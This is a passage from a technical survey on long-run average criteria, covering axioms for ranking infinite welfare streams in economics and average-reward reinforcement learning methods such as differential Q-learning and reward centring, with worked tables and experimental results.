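| Doubling blocks | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1/3 to 2/3 |

Mean consistency narrows the last range. After any large enough number of generations, the doubling-block stream has a mean below 0.7, so a constant 0.7 must be at least as good. The same reasoning applies to any constant above 2/3 and, in reverse, to any constant below 1/3. Every value from 1/3 to 2/3 remains possible. Applying a Banach limit to the values of C_n at the ends of the blocks of 1s gives 2/3, using the ends of the blocks of 0s gives 1/3, and mixtures of the two give the values in between. The axioms therefore don't single out 1/2, the value that logarithmic averaging gives.

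### Other routes to the average

Marinacci looked for a justification of the lower limit of the averages, the usual criterion for patient players. His agent has a set of possible weightings of time and judges each stream by the least favourable one. If the agent also ignores any finite number of initial steps and satisfies a mild independence condition, a stream's value is the lowest that any Banach limit gives it. This criterion gives 0 to the stream with alternating runs of 0s and 1s of length 1, 2, 3, ..., although half its entries are 1s in the long run.

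Marinacci then adds patience. When a stream has finitely many steps, a patient agent is indifferent to any reordering, but for infinite streams this requirement is too strong. We can reorder a stream that alternates between 0 and 1 so that the 1s come only at every fourth step. An agent indifferent to all reorderings would have to call the two streams equally good, and Marinacci shows that such an agent ranks streams only by the lower limit of the rewards themselves. He therefore requires indifference only to reorderings that preserve how often each level of reward occurs. With a technical condition, this gives what he calls the Pólya index. To calculate it, we take the lower limit of the average over the last fraction ε of the steps so far, then let ε go to 0. The index equals the Cesàro average when that exists, and otherwise the lowest value in the third column of the table.

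For the doubling-block stream, the Pólya index is 0, because the last tenth of the steps often lies entirely within a block of 0s. Marinacci shows that a smaller set of weightings gives the lower limit of C_n, but he couldn't say which further axiom would select that set. Mean consistency at least excludes the Pólya index, which ranks this stream below a constant stream of 0.3 even though the doubling-block stream's running average never falls below 1/3.

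In papers from 1995 and 1998, Lauwers assumed that the rule is linear. He also required indifference to every permutation π for which π(t)/t approaches 1, including many that move infinitely many generations. Nakamura needs indifference only to finite permutations, but he has to add mean consistency.

All these approaches take well-being as a given number. In *A Characterization of Cesàro Average Utility*, Pivato (2020) instead starts from preferences between streams of outcomes and derives a continuous utility function whose long-run average represents them. His main axiom, separability, requires that generations with the same outcome in both streams not affect the comparison. The result applies only to a restricted set of streams, roughly those in which outcomes occur with definite long-run frequencies.

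*A simple and general axiomatization of average utility maximization for infinite streams* (Li and Wakker, 2024) assumes less. Its main conditions apply only to streams that repeat a cycle, and it doesn't assume continuity. Li and Wakker also use cycles to measure utility. Suppose society is indifferent between a middling outcome forever and a repeated cycle of three good outcomes and one bad one. If the good outcome has utility 1 and the bad one 0, the middling outcome has utility 3/4. They extend the ranking to other streams by taking long initial segments of each stream, repeating them forever, and comparing the results with cyclical streams. This works only for streams whose averages converge, so their theorem doesn't apply to the doubling blocks.

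### Keeping every improvement

Jonsson and Voorneveld keep strong Pareto and give up completeness. They count u as at least as good as v if the lower limit of

(u_1 - v_1) + γ(u_2 - v_2) + γ^2(u_3 - v_3) + ...

is at least 0 as γ approaches 1. They call this limit-discounted utilitarianism. It is Veinott's level-0 test applied to streams of well-being, so it agrees with the average when the averages of u and v exist and differ, and a gain for a single generation can break a tie.

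A compensation principle supports ranking streams by their long-run average. Under this principle, if a stream u has average c, then delaying u by one generation and giving the new first generation c produces a stream as good as u. For the alternating stream a, b, a, b, ..., we can derive the value of c from more familiar principles. Suppose (c, u) is as good as u. If adding the same first generation to two streams never changes their ranking, then (c, c, u) is as good as (c, u), and so as good as u. But (c, c, u) and u differ only in their first two generations, which are c, c in one and a, b in the other. With strong Pareto, finite anonymity and additivity, the two streams can be equally good only if c = (a + b)/2, which is the average of u.

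The compensation principle, strong Pareto and full additivity together determine the ranking of any two streams whose difference eventually repeats a cycle or has a convergent sum. To see how, let s be the stream whose entry at each date is u's total so far minus v's, and suppose s is bounded with average m. Then u - v = s - (0, s), so by additivity, u ≿ v exactly when s ≿ (0, s). By the compensation principle, s is as good as (m, s). The streams (m, s) and (0, s) differ only in the first generation, so by strong Pareto, u ≿ v exactly when m ≥ 0.

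Under this criterion, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... is better than 0, 1, 0, 1, ... by 1/2, whereas Nakamura's periodic anonymity makes them equally good. Jonsson and Voorneveld note that treating them as equally good would violate either strong Pareto or the principle about adding a common first generation. If the two streams were equally good, putting a 0 in front of both would make 0, 1, 0, 1, ... and 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ... equally good. Then 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ... and 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ... would also be equally good, although the first generation is better off in the former and no other is worse off.

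The criterion can't rank every pair of streams. For example, the Abel mean of the stream of 1s with factorial gaps has lower and upper limits of 3/4 and 1. If we delay this stream by one generation and give the new first generation an amount between 3/4 and 1, the criterion ranks neither the original stream nor the delayed one above the other.

*Big Advance in Infinite Ethics* describes a later result by Adam Jonsson that the criterion can compare any two streams from finite Markov decision processes. This holds for stationary policies, because their discounted totals are ratios of polynomials in γ, but it can't hold for all policies. Even a process with one state can produce both the doubling-block stream and its complement, and the difference between their discounted totals keeps changing sign as γ approaches 1.

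In a 2015 paper, Jonsson and Voorneveld gave conditions under which a stream with a higher average must be strictly better. According to Nakamura, they didn't determine what happens when the averages are equal or don't exist.

### Gains that the average ignores

The main objection to the long-run average is that enormous benefits can leave it unchanged. Sparing the first million generations from misery doesn't change it, and neither does helping every generation whose number is a perfect square. Even a gain for every generation can leave it unchanged. If generation t gains 1/t, the total gain is infinite, but the long-run average gain is 0.

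Diamond's example is part of the defence. Under finite anonymity and continuity, u and v are equally good, although v gives the first generation 1 more. If we also accept full additivity, we can subtract u from both, so (1, 0, 0, ...) is as good as (0, 0, 0, ...). Multiplying every entry in the example by a constant gives the same result for a gain of any size, and repeating the argument covers any finite number of generations. So anyone who accepts these three principles must ignore gains to finitely many generations, whether or not they use the average.

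Continuity seems the easiest to give up. Suppose we can give 1 to a single generation or ε to every generation. Limit-discounted utilitarianism prefers the second option for every positive ε, however small, but prefers the first when ε is 0. This violates continuity, but we'd expect it if infinitely many small gains outweigh one large one and a single gain still counts for something. Li and Wakker note that no finite set of observed choices can test continuity on its own, and that we don't know exactly what it adds when combined with other axioms. But continuity lets an economist ignore tiny errors in estimates of well-being.

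Another reply is that the average still respects the improvements that matter most. Khan and Stinchcombe (2018), in *Planning for the long run*, study rankings that treat present and future people equally and respect the Pareto criterion except for "null sets" of generations, those too sparse to count. Li and Wakker show that the average satisfies even strong Pareto for streams that repeat a cycle, because any improvement that keeps the stream cyclical recurs forever. Li and Wakker also observe that if levels of well-being come in steps of at least some fixed size, which rules out the gain of 1/t, a gain for every generation always raises the average. But neither point covers a change that affects only the first million generations, since the stream then no longer repeats a cycle from the beginning, and a million generations are too few to affect an infinite average.

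Khan and Stinchcombe (2014), in *Patient Preferences, Intergenerational Equity and the Precautionary Principle*, interpret patience as fitting a belief that society will last a very long time. On this view, the average is an approximation. If society lasts a billion generations, raising the well-being of the first million from -1 to 1 increases the average by 0.002. Neglecting this gain is reasonable when another policy would raise the average by 0.1, but not when two policies are otherwise identical. The approximation therefore supports using the average to compare policies whose averages differ, but not treating ties as true indifference.

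Chichilnisky (2013), in *Sustainable Development*, requires that neither the present nor the future dictate the ranking. The long-run average fails because it depends only on the distant future, and a discounted sum fails because the distant future can never overturn a strict preference based on enough early generations. Adding half of the average to half of the discounted sum would satisfy both requirements, but it would no longer treat generations equally. With γ = 0.99 and the discounted sum scaled by 1 - γ, a gain of 1 to the first generation would raise the combined value by 0.005, while the same gain to the hundredth would raise it by about 0.0018.

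The average isn't fully impartial, since it depends on the order of the generations. We can rearrange 1, 0, 1, 0, ... into 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, ... without changing anyone's well-being, because there are infinitely many 1s and 0s, but the average falls from 1/2 to 1/4. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) argues that finite anonymity therefore misses part of Ramsey's idea that a generation's position in time shouldn't matter. If a single generation contained infinitely many people, they would have no natural order in time, and it would be unclear how to take the average.

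## How do learning agents use the average as an objective?

A learning agent can maximise its long-run average reward by keeping a running estimate of that average and subtracting it from every reward. This provably works in finite processes where the agent can always recover from its mistakes, and two methods from 2026 partly relax these conditions. Researchers disagree about whether the average should replace discounting in the definition of a task. In experiments, subtracting the average also helps agents that discount future rewards.

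### Rankings that only one objective can produce

Designers usually specify a program's goal with a reward function and a discount factor. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares this method with sixteen others, including the long-run average of a reward function. It examines which rankings of stationary policies each method can produce in a process with finitely many states and actions.

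Suppose a machine is in a state that pays 1 per step. At each step it leaves with probability ε, which its policy controls, for a state that pays 0 forever. If ε is 0, the average is 1. If ε is positive, however small, the machine is certain to leave eventually, so the average is 0. The expected reward at step t is (1 - ε)^t, so the Abel mean is

(1 - γ)/(1 - γ(1 - ε)),

which changes continuously with ε.

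| ε | Long-run average | Abel mean, γ = 0.99 | Abel mean, γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.500 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.910 | 0.091 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.010 |

The average ranks the policy with ε = 0 above all the others, which it ranks equally. No discounted objective can produce this ranking, whatever its reward function. A discounted value changes continuously with the policy, so if every positive ε gave the same value, ε = 0 would give that value too. Subramani and colleagues use this continuity to prove that the average can express rankings that discounting can't.

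A discounted objective can express some preferences that the average can't, because the average ignores early rewards. If two actions at the first step lead to the same final state, a discounted objective can rank the one with higher early rewards above the other, but the average ranks them equally.

These results concern whole rankings of policies. In a finite process, maximizing discounted reward with a discount factor close enough to 1 still gives a policy with the highest average. Subramani and colleagues compare whole rankings because training often stops short of the best policy, and ranking imperfect policies well probably gives a better training signal. By that standard the average does badly in the example, since it does not improve when ε falls from 0.5 to 0.0001.

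Whether the objective should favor a small ε depends on how long the machine will run. If ε, the chance of leaving the good state at each step, is one in a billion, the machine has a 99.9% chance of staying in that state for a million steps. A designer who expects it to run for that long would be unlikely to rank this policy equal to one with ε = 0.5, but a designer who needs the machine to stay in the good state forever might.

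An average can also rank policies without a reward function. Colaço Carr and colleagues start from preferences between state-action pairs. These preferences can form a cycle, for example when users prefer a robot's first gait to its second, the second to the third and the third to the first. No reward function can represent such a cycle. To compare two policies, they draw one state-action pair from each policy's long-run frequencies and take the expected strength of preference between the two pairs. In a finite unichain process, some stationary policy does at least as well as every other policy in this comparison, and a linear program finds it in polynomial time. If the robot can switch gaits freely and the three preferences are equally strong, the best policy uses each gait a third of the time.

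### Why jumps make learning hard

Many programs learn by making small changes to a policy and keeping those that help. In the machine example, changing one positive ε to another leaves the average at 0, so comparing averages doesn't show which direction is better. The Abel mean at γ = 0.99 rises from 0.990 to 1 as ε falls from 0.0001 to 0, which shows that a smaller ε is better.

Exploration makes the problem worse. Many programs give every action a positive probability to keep trying them all. Such a program can never set ε to exactly 0, so every policy it can follow has an average of 0, although the best average is 1. In Wang and Atia's example of a jump, leaving led to the better state, so exploration did no harm.

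Short runs can also mislead, as in that example. At ε = 0.0001, about 90% of 1,000-step runs never leave the first state, so their measured average is exactly 1. Once a run leaves the first state, it provides no further data about that state.

### Differential Q-learning

Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. Each entry estimates the total future reward from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the program moves the entry towards the reward it received plus γ times the largest entry at the next state. Without γ, the entries could grow forever.

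Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, drop γ and subtract ĝ, a running estimate of the best achievable gain. Their algorithm is called differential Q-learning. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s'. The program first calculates the error

δ = r - ĝ + (the largest entry at s') - Q(s, a).

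It then makes two updates:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

ĝ ← ĝ + ηαδ

Here α is a small step size, and η is a positive constant that sets how fast ĝ moves compared with the table.

Subtracting ĝ keeps the totals finite, as γ did. The entries now estimate the total amount by which future rewards exceed the average, a quantity similar to the bias. The errors tend to be positive when ĝ is too low and negative when it is too high, so they tend to move ĝ toward the correct value.

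The table follows the original van, which always drives, with α and η both equal to 1/2 and all estimates starting at 0.

| Step | Van starts at | Reward | δ | New entry for driving from there | New ĝ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Depot | 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | Customer's door | 0 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 3 | Depot | 1 | 0.313 | 0.656 | 0.391 |
| 4 | Customer's door | 0 | 0.141 | 0.195 | 0.426 |
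| 5 | Depot | 1 | 0.113 | 0.713 | 0.454 |
| 6 | Customer's door | 0 | 0.063 | 0.227 | 0.470 |

If the van continues, ĝ tends to 1/2 and the two entries tend to 0.75 and 0.25. The entries then differ by 1/2, the same difference as between the biases of the two places. Adding the same constant to every entry would not change the agent's choices.

An agent that explores earns less than the best policy would, so setting ĝ to the plain average of its rewards so far would make ĝ too low. Suppose the van can also stay where it is, earning 0 at the depot and 0.2 at the customer's door, and does so at a random 5% of steps to explore. Its plain average tends to 0.48, while the best gain is 0.5. If ĝ is updated with the error δ instead, it can still converge to 0.5, because δ uses the best entry at the next state, whatever the agent does there.

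Learning a separate estimate of the average goes back to Anton Schwartz's R-learning, published in 1993 without a proof of convergence. Wan and colleagues prove that their version converges. Every change in ĝ is η times the change in the sum of all the entries, so ĝ always equals η times that sum, minus a constant. The two updates therefore reduce to one, which has the same form as the update in RVI Q-learning, an earlier method by Jinane Abounadi, Dimitri Bertsekas and Vivek Borkar. Wan and colleagues extend the convergence proof for that method.

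RVI Q-learning subtracts a number taken from the table, such as the entry for one chosen state and action, instead of a separate ĝ. Wan and colleagues compared it with differential Q-learning on a task in which customers worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 queue for ten servers and the program accepts or rejects whoever is next. They ran each method 30 times at each setting, for 80,000 steps per run. Both typically improved from a reward of about 2.2 per step to about 2.6, while the best possible was close to 2.7. RVI Q-learning learned slowly if its chosen entry belonged to a rare situation, such as all ten servers being free. The speed of differential Q-learning varied little over a wide range of α and η. This is only one task, but the difficulty with RVI Q-learning is real, since a designer may not know in advance which situations a good policy will often meet.

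### What the guarantees assume

The convergence proof requires the learner to update every entry infinitely often, keep the numbers of updates to different entries within a fixed ratio, and shrink its step sizes at a suitable rate. The process must be communicating, which means that for any two states, some policy can lead from the first to the second. The correct entries must also be unique up to an added constant.

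*A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rojas and Lee, 2025) explains why researchers usually make different assumptions for evaluating a policy and for finding the best one. To evaluate a policy, researchers assume that it produces a unichain Markov chain, so its average reward is the same from every starting state. To find the best policy, they assume a communicating process, so the best achievable average is the same from every starting state. Under these assumptions, Rojas and Lee also learn how per-step rewards vary in the long run, which distinguishes a constant reward of 1/2 from a fair coin flip that pays 0 or 1.

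A communicating process can still have jumps, but a learner that explores can work around them. If the machine could return to the state with reward 1, a policy that left that state with probability 0.001 and returned with probability 0.1 would spend about 99% of its time there.

Many analyses also assume that chains are aperiodic. According to Colaço Carr and colleagues, this makes the average frequencies of states and actions converge fast enough. The theorem about differential Q-learning doesn't require aperiodicity, so it applies to the van, whose period is 2.

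In *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs*, Arda and Eryilmaz (2026) assume much more. Under every policy, the chain must be aperiodic and every state must be reachable from every other. Each state's long-run share of time then stays above some positive minimum. They need this minimum because their method may improve slowly if the current policy rarely visits states that the best policy visits often. With discounting, a designer can give every state some weight by starting runs in all of them, but this doesn't help with the average because it doesn't depend on where a run started.

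In return, they get much better bounds on how much data is required. Suppose there are 100 states and 10 actions, and the chain's starting state has almost no effect after about 50 steps. The factor in their bound that depends on these three numbers is then about eight times smaller than in the best earlier bound for such methods.

### When some mistakes are permanent

If the machine can't return to the paying state, its process isn't communicating. Two papers from 2026 allow such processes, in different ways.

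Lee and Ryu use a policy gradient method, which repeatedly adjusts the probabilities of actions in the direction that raises the average. They use the fact that all policies giving every action a positive probability have the same transient states. In transient states, the method compares actions by the expected gain of the next state, and in recurrent states by their differential values. It also keeps every action's probability above a small minimum.

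With enough data, the method finds a policy nearly as good as the best one that gives every action a positive probability. This guarantee is useful for a new van that can choose its permanent route, because a policy that picks the busy route 99% of the time has a gain of 0.99. It is useless for the machine, because every policy that gives all actions a positive probability has a gain of 0 there.

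Yu and Heidt's method would find the machine's best policy. It starts from a graph that shows which states each action can lead to, without the probabilities. It uses John Bather's decomposition to divide the states into transient ones and groups within which the agent can move around indefinitely. RVI Q-learning estimates the best gain inside each group, and ordinary Q-learning then determines whether the agent should stay in a group or leave it. For the machine, staying in the first state gives 1 and leaving gives 0, so the agent should stay. Yu and Heidt prove that the estimated gains converge to the best ones and that after a finite time the method produces only policies with the best gain.

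But the method needs data from all the relevant parts of the process, and a single run may not provide it. A machine that has left the first state can't return to collect more data there. The designer therefore needs a simulator or several machines, and what one machine learns from a permanent mistake can help only the others.

### Does discounting belong in the problem?

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto argue in the 2018 edition of their textbook that discounting should not be part of the definition of a continuing task, meaning one that never ends or restarts. One of their arguments uses an identity that Dewanto and Gallagher also derive. Averaging a policy's discounted totals over the states it visits in the long run, then multiplying by 1 - γ, gives the policy's gain for any γ. At γ = 0.9, the van's totals are 5.26 from the depot and 4.74 from the customer's door. Their mean is 5, and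 a tenth of that is the gain, 1/2. γ therefore has no effect on how policies rank by this average.

The argument depends on measuring reward from the states the agent visits in the long run. Measured from there, 2 per step is twice as good as 1 per step at every γ. But measured from the start, as we saw earlier, 1 per step now beats 2 per step after 100 empty steps at γ = 0.99. Someone who cares about those empty steps could therefore reject the identity as irrelevant. And if γ represents something real, such as an interest rate, it is part of the problem definition.

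Dewanto and Gallagher favour the average when the discount factor γ represents nothing real. They point out that researchers who train programs with discounting usually judge them by undiscounted rewards over trials of fixed length, and this is much closer to measuring the average. In a recurrent process, where every policy keeps returning to every state, a policy with the best average is also Blackwell optimal, so there is no need to search for a high enough γ. This isn't true of processes with transient states, where policies with the same average can still differ in important ways.

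They also list three practical advantages of discounting. First, the theory is the same for all finite processes, whether or not they are communicating. Second, each round of exact updates to a table of values shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ, whereas undiscounted updates may cycle. Third, a lower γ makes estimates less noisy, though also more biased. When they wrote in 2021, a method that could handle unequal gains was still a goal. Yu and Heidt's method now handles them for finite processes with a known graph.

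Their experiments are less decisive than their arguments. In a grid navigation task, discounted Q-learning found worse policies when γ was below about 0.83 and learned more slowly when it was well above that. Near 0.83, it learned quickly and reached the best average or came close. The main drawback of discounting in this task was therefore having to find the right γ. In two other tasks, a program that maximised the average over repeated episodes learned faster than one that maximised the total reward of a single episode. That comparison didn't include a discounted program.

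In *On Average Versus Discounted Reward Temporal-Difference Learning*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (2002) question whether averaging has a computational advantage over discounting. They study programs that estimate the value of a state as a weighted sum of features (basis functions), one of which usually has the same value in every state. They show that as the discount factor γ approaches 1, the discounted program's estimates approach the averaging program's. If the designer scales the constant feature suitably, the two programs also behave similarly while they are learning. In their view, some earlier experiments may have found that averaging learned faster because the constant feature was poorly scaled.

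Arda and Eryilmaz argue that results about the average need their own proofs. Known bounds on the errors of discounted methods can grow like the fifth power of 1/(1 - γ). Multiplying by 1 - γ to get an error per step still leaves the fourth power, so the bound becomes useless as γ approaches 1. This doesn't show that discounted methods perform badly when γ is close to 1.

### Subtracting the average while discounting

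A learning agent can discount rewards and still use the average. In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) keep the discount factor γ but subtract an estimate of the average reward from every reward. They treat γ as a setting of the algorithm and judge agents by their average reward.

Their simplest example is a loop of three states, A, B and C. The move from A to B gives a reward of 3 and the other two moves give none, so the gain is 1.

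| State | Discounted total, γ = 0.8 | Centred total, γ = 0.8 | Discounted total, γ = 0.99 | Centred total, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.15 | 1.15 | 101.01 | 1.01 |
| B | 3.93 | -1.07 | 98.99 | -1.01 |
| C | 4.92 | -0.08 | 99.99 | -0.01 |

At γ = 0.99, the totals are all close to 100 and differ by at most about 2, so a program that estimates each total separately and is off by 2% can easily rank the states wrongly. Adding 100 to every reward would raise the discounted totals by 10,000 but leave the centred ones unchanged.

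Centring is closely related to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's point about scaling. Suppose a discounted program has a constant feature of size c with weight w. The feature then adds cw to every estimated value. An update changes w by αδc, and so changes cw by αδc^2. If we instead centre the rewards and update ĝ as in differential Q-learning, we remove ĝ/(1 - γ) from every value, and each update changes this amount by ηαδ/(1 - γ). The two programs have the same errors δ, and so are equivalent, if c^2 = η/(1 - γ) and they start from matching estimates. With η = 1, the constant feature should have size 10 at γ = 0.99 and about 32 at γ = 0.999. At least for these simple programs, the benefit of centring comes from learning the common part of all the values quickly, and doesn't require a different objective.

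### Tests with robots and video games

In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) tested five widely used algorithms that learn with neural networks: DDPG, TD3, SAC, PPO and DQN. They removed the time limits from fifteen simulated robot tasks and six Atari games. In some tasks nothing resets the robot, in others it returns to its starting position after a fall, and in the rest the agent decides when to reset. They ran each combination of algorithm and task ten times, for one to five million steps per run.

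The next table gives results for SAC in the five tasks with automatic resets. Each figure is the percentage change in reward per step, measured from the reward of a random policy, so a loss of more than 100% means doing worse than random. For the second column, the extra 100 was subtracted back out before scoring.

| Task | γ raised from 0.99 to 0.999 | 100 added to every reward | Rewards centred |
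|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | -9% | -55% | +2% |
| Ant | -9% | -85% | +3% |
| Hopper | -8% | -21% | +8% |
| Humanoid | -68% | -114% | +58% |
| Walker2d | -16% | -44% | +8% |

The smaller differences may be due to chance. Adding 100 to every reward doesn't change which policy is best in a continuing task, so these losses come entirely from how the algorithms learn. With centring, the algorithms were no longer sensitive to such a shift.

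Across the fifteen robot tasks, centring raised SAC's score by 158% on average, but almost all of that came from a single swimming task, where the gain was 2,273%. The median gain was 3% for SAC, 4% for PPO, 10% for DDPG and 11% for TD3. On the Atari games, DQN improved by 11% on average. Each figure compares the best settings found with and without centring. Because centring adds a setting, more combinations may have been tried with it, which would favour it in this comparison.

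In Naik and colleagues' smaller tasks, centring let γ approach 1 without harming long-term performance. In these larger tasks, Wan and colleagues found that performance still declined as γ approached 1, though much less than without centring, so choosing γ carefully is still worthwhile. The results are good evidence for subtracting the average, but all five algorithms still used discounting, so the results don't show whether programs that maximise the average directly would do better.

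The study also shows how a continuing objective changes behaviour. Wan and colleagues trained SAC to control a humanoid robot in two ways. One version counted only the rewards up to the next fall, and the other counted all rewards, with a penalty of 10 for each fall. Over 10,000 steps, the first version fell about once and earned 6.2 per step, while the second fell about 160 times but earned 8.0, because running fast gained more reward than the falls lost. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 cut the number of falls from about 215 to 2 and hardly reduced the reward excluding penalties.

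The tasks without resets were often the hardest, even though Wan and colleagues had chosen or modified them so that the robot could always recover. They left out Hopper, which can't stand up after a fall. In a task where a humanoid had to stand up from the floor, DDPG stayed near one poor position for a long time. SAC's score on this task roughly tripled when the researchers returned the robot to its starting position at random, about once every 100, 1,000 or 10,000 steps. Without resets, a program still has to find the way back that the usual assumption guarantees.
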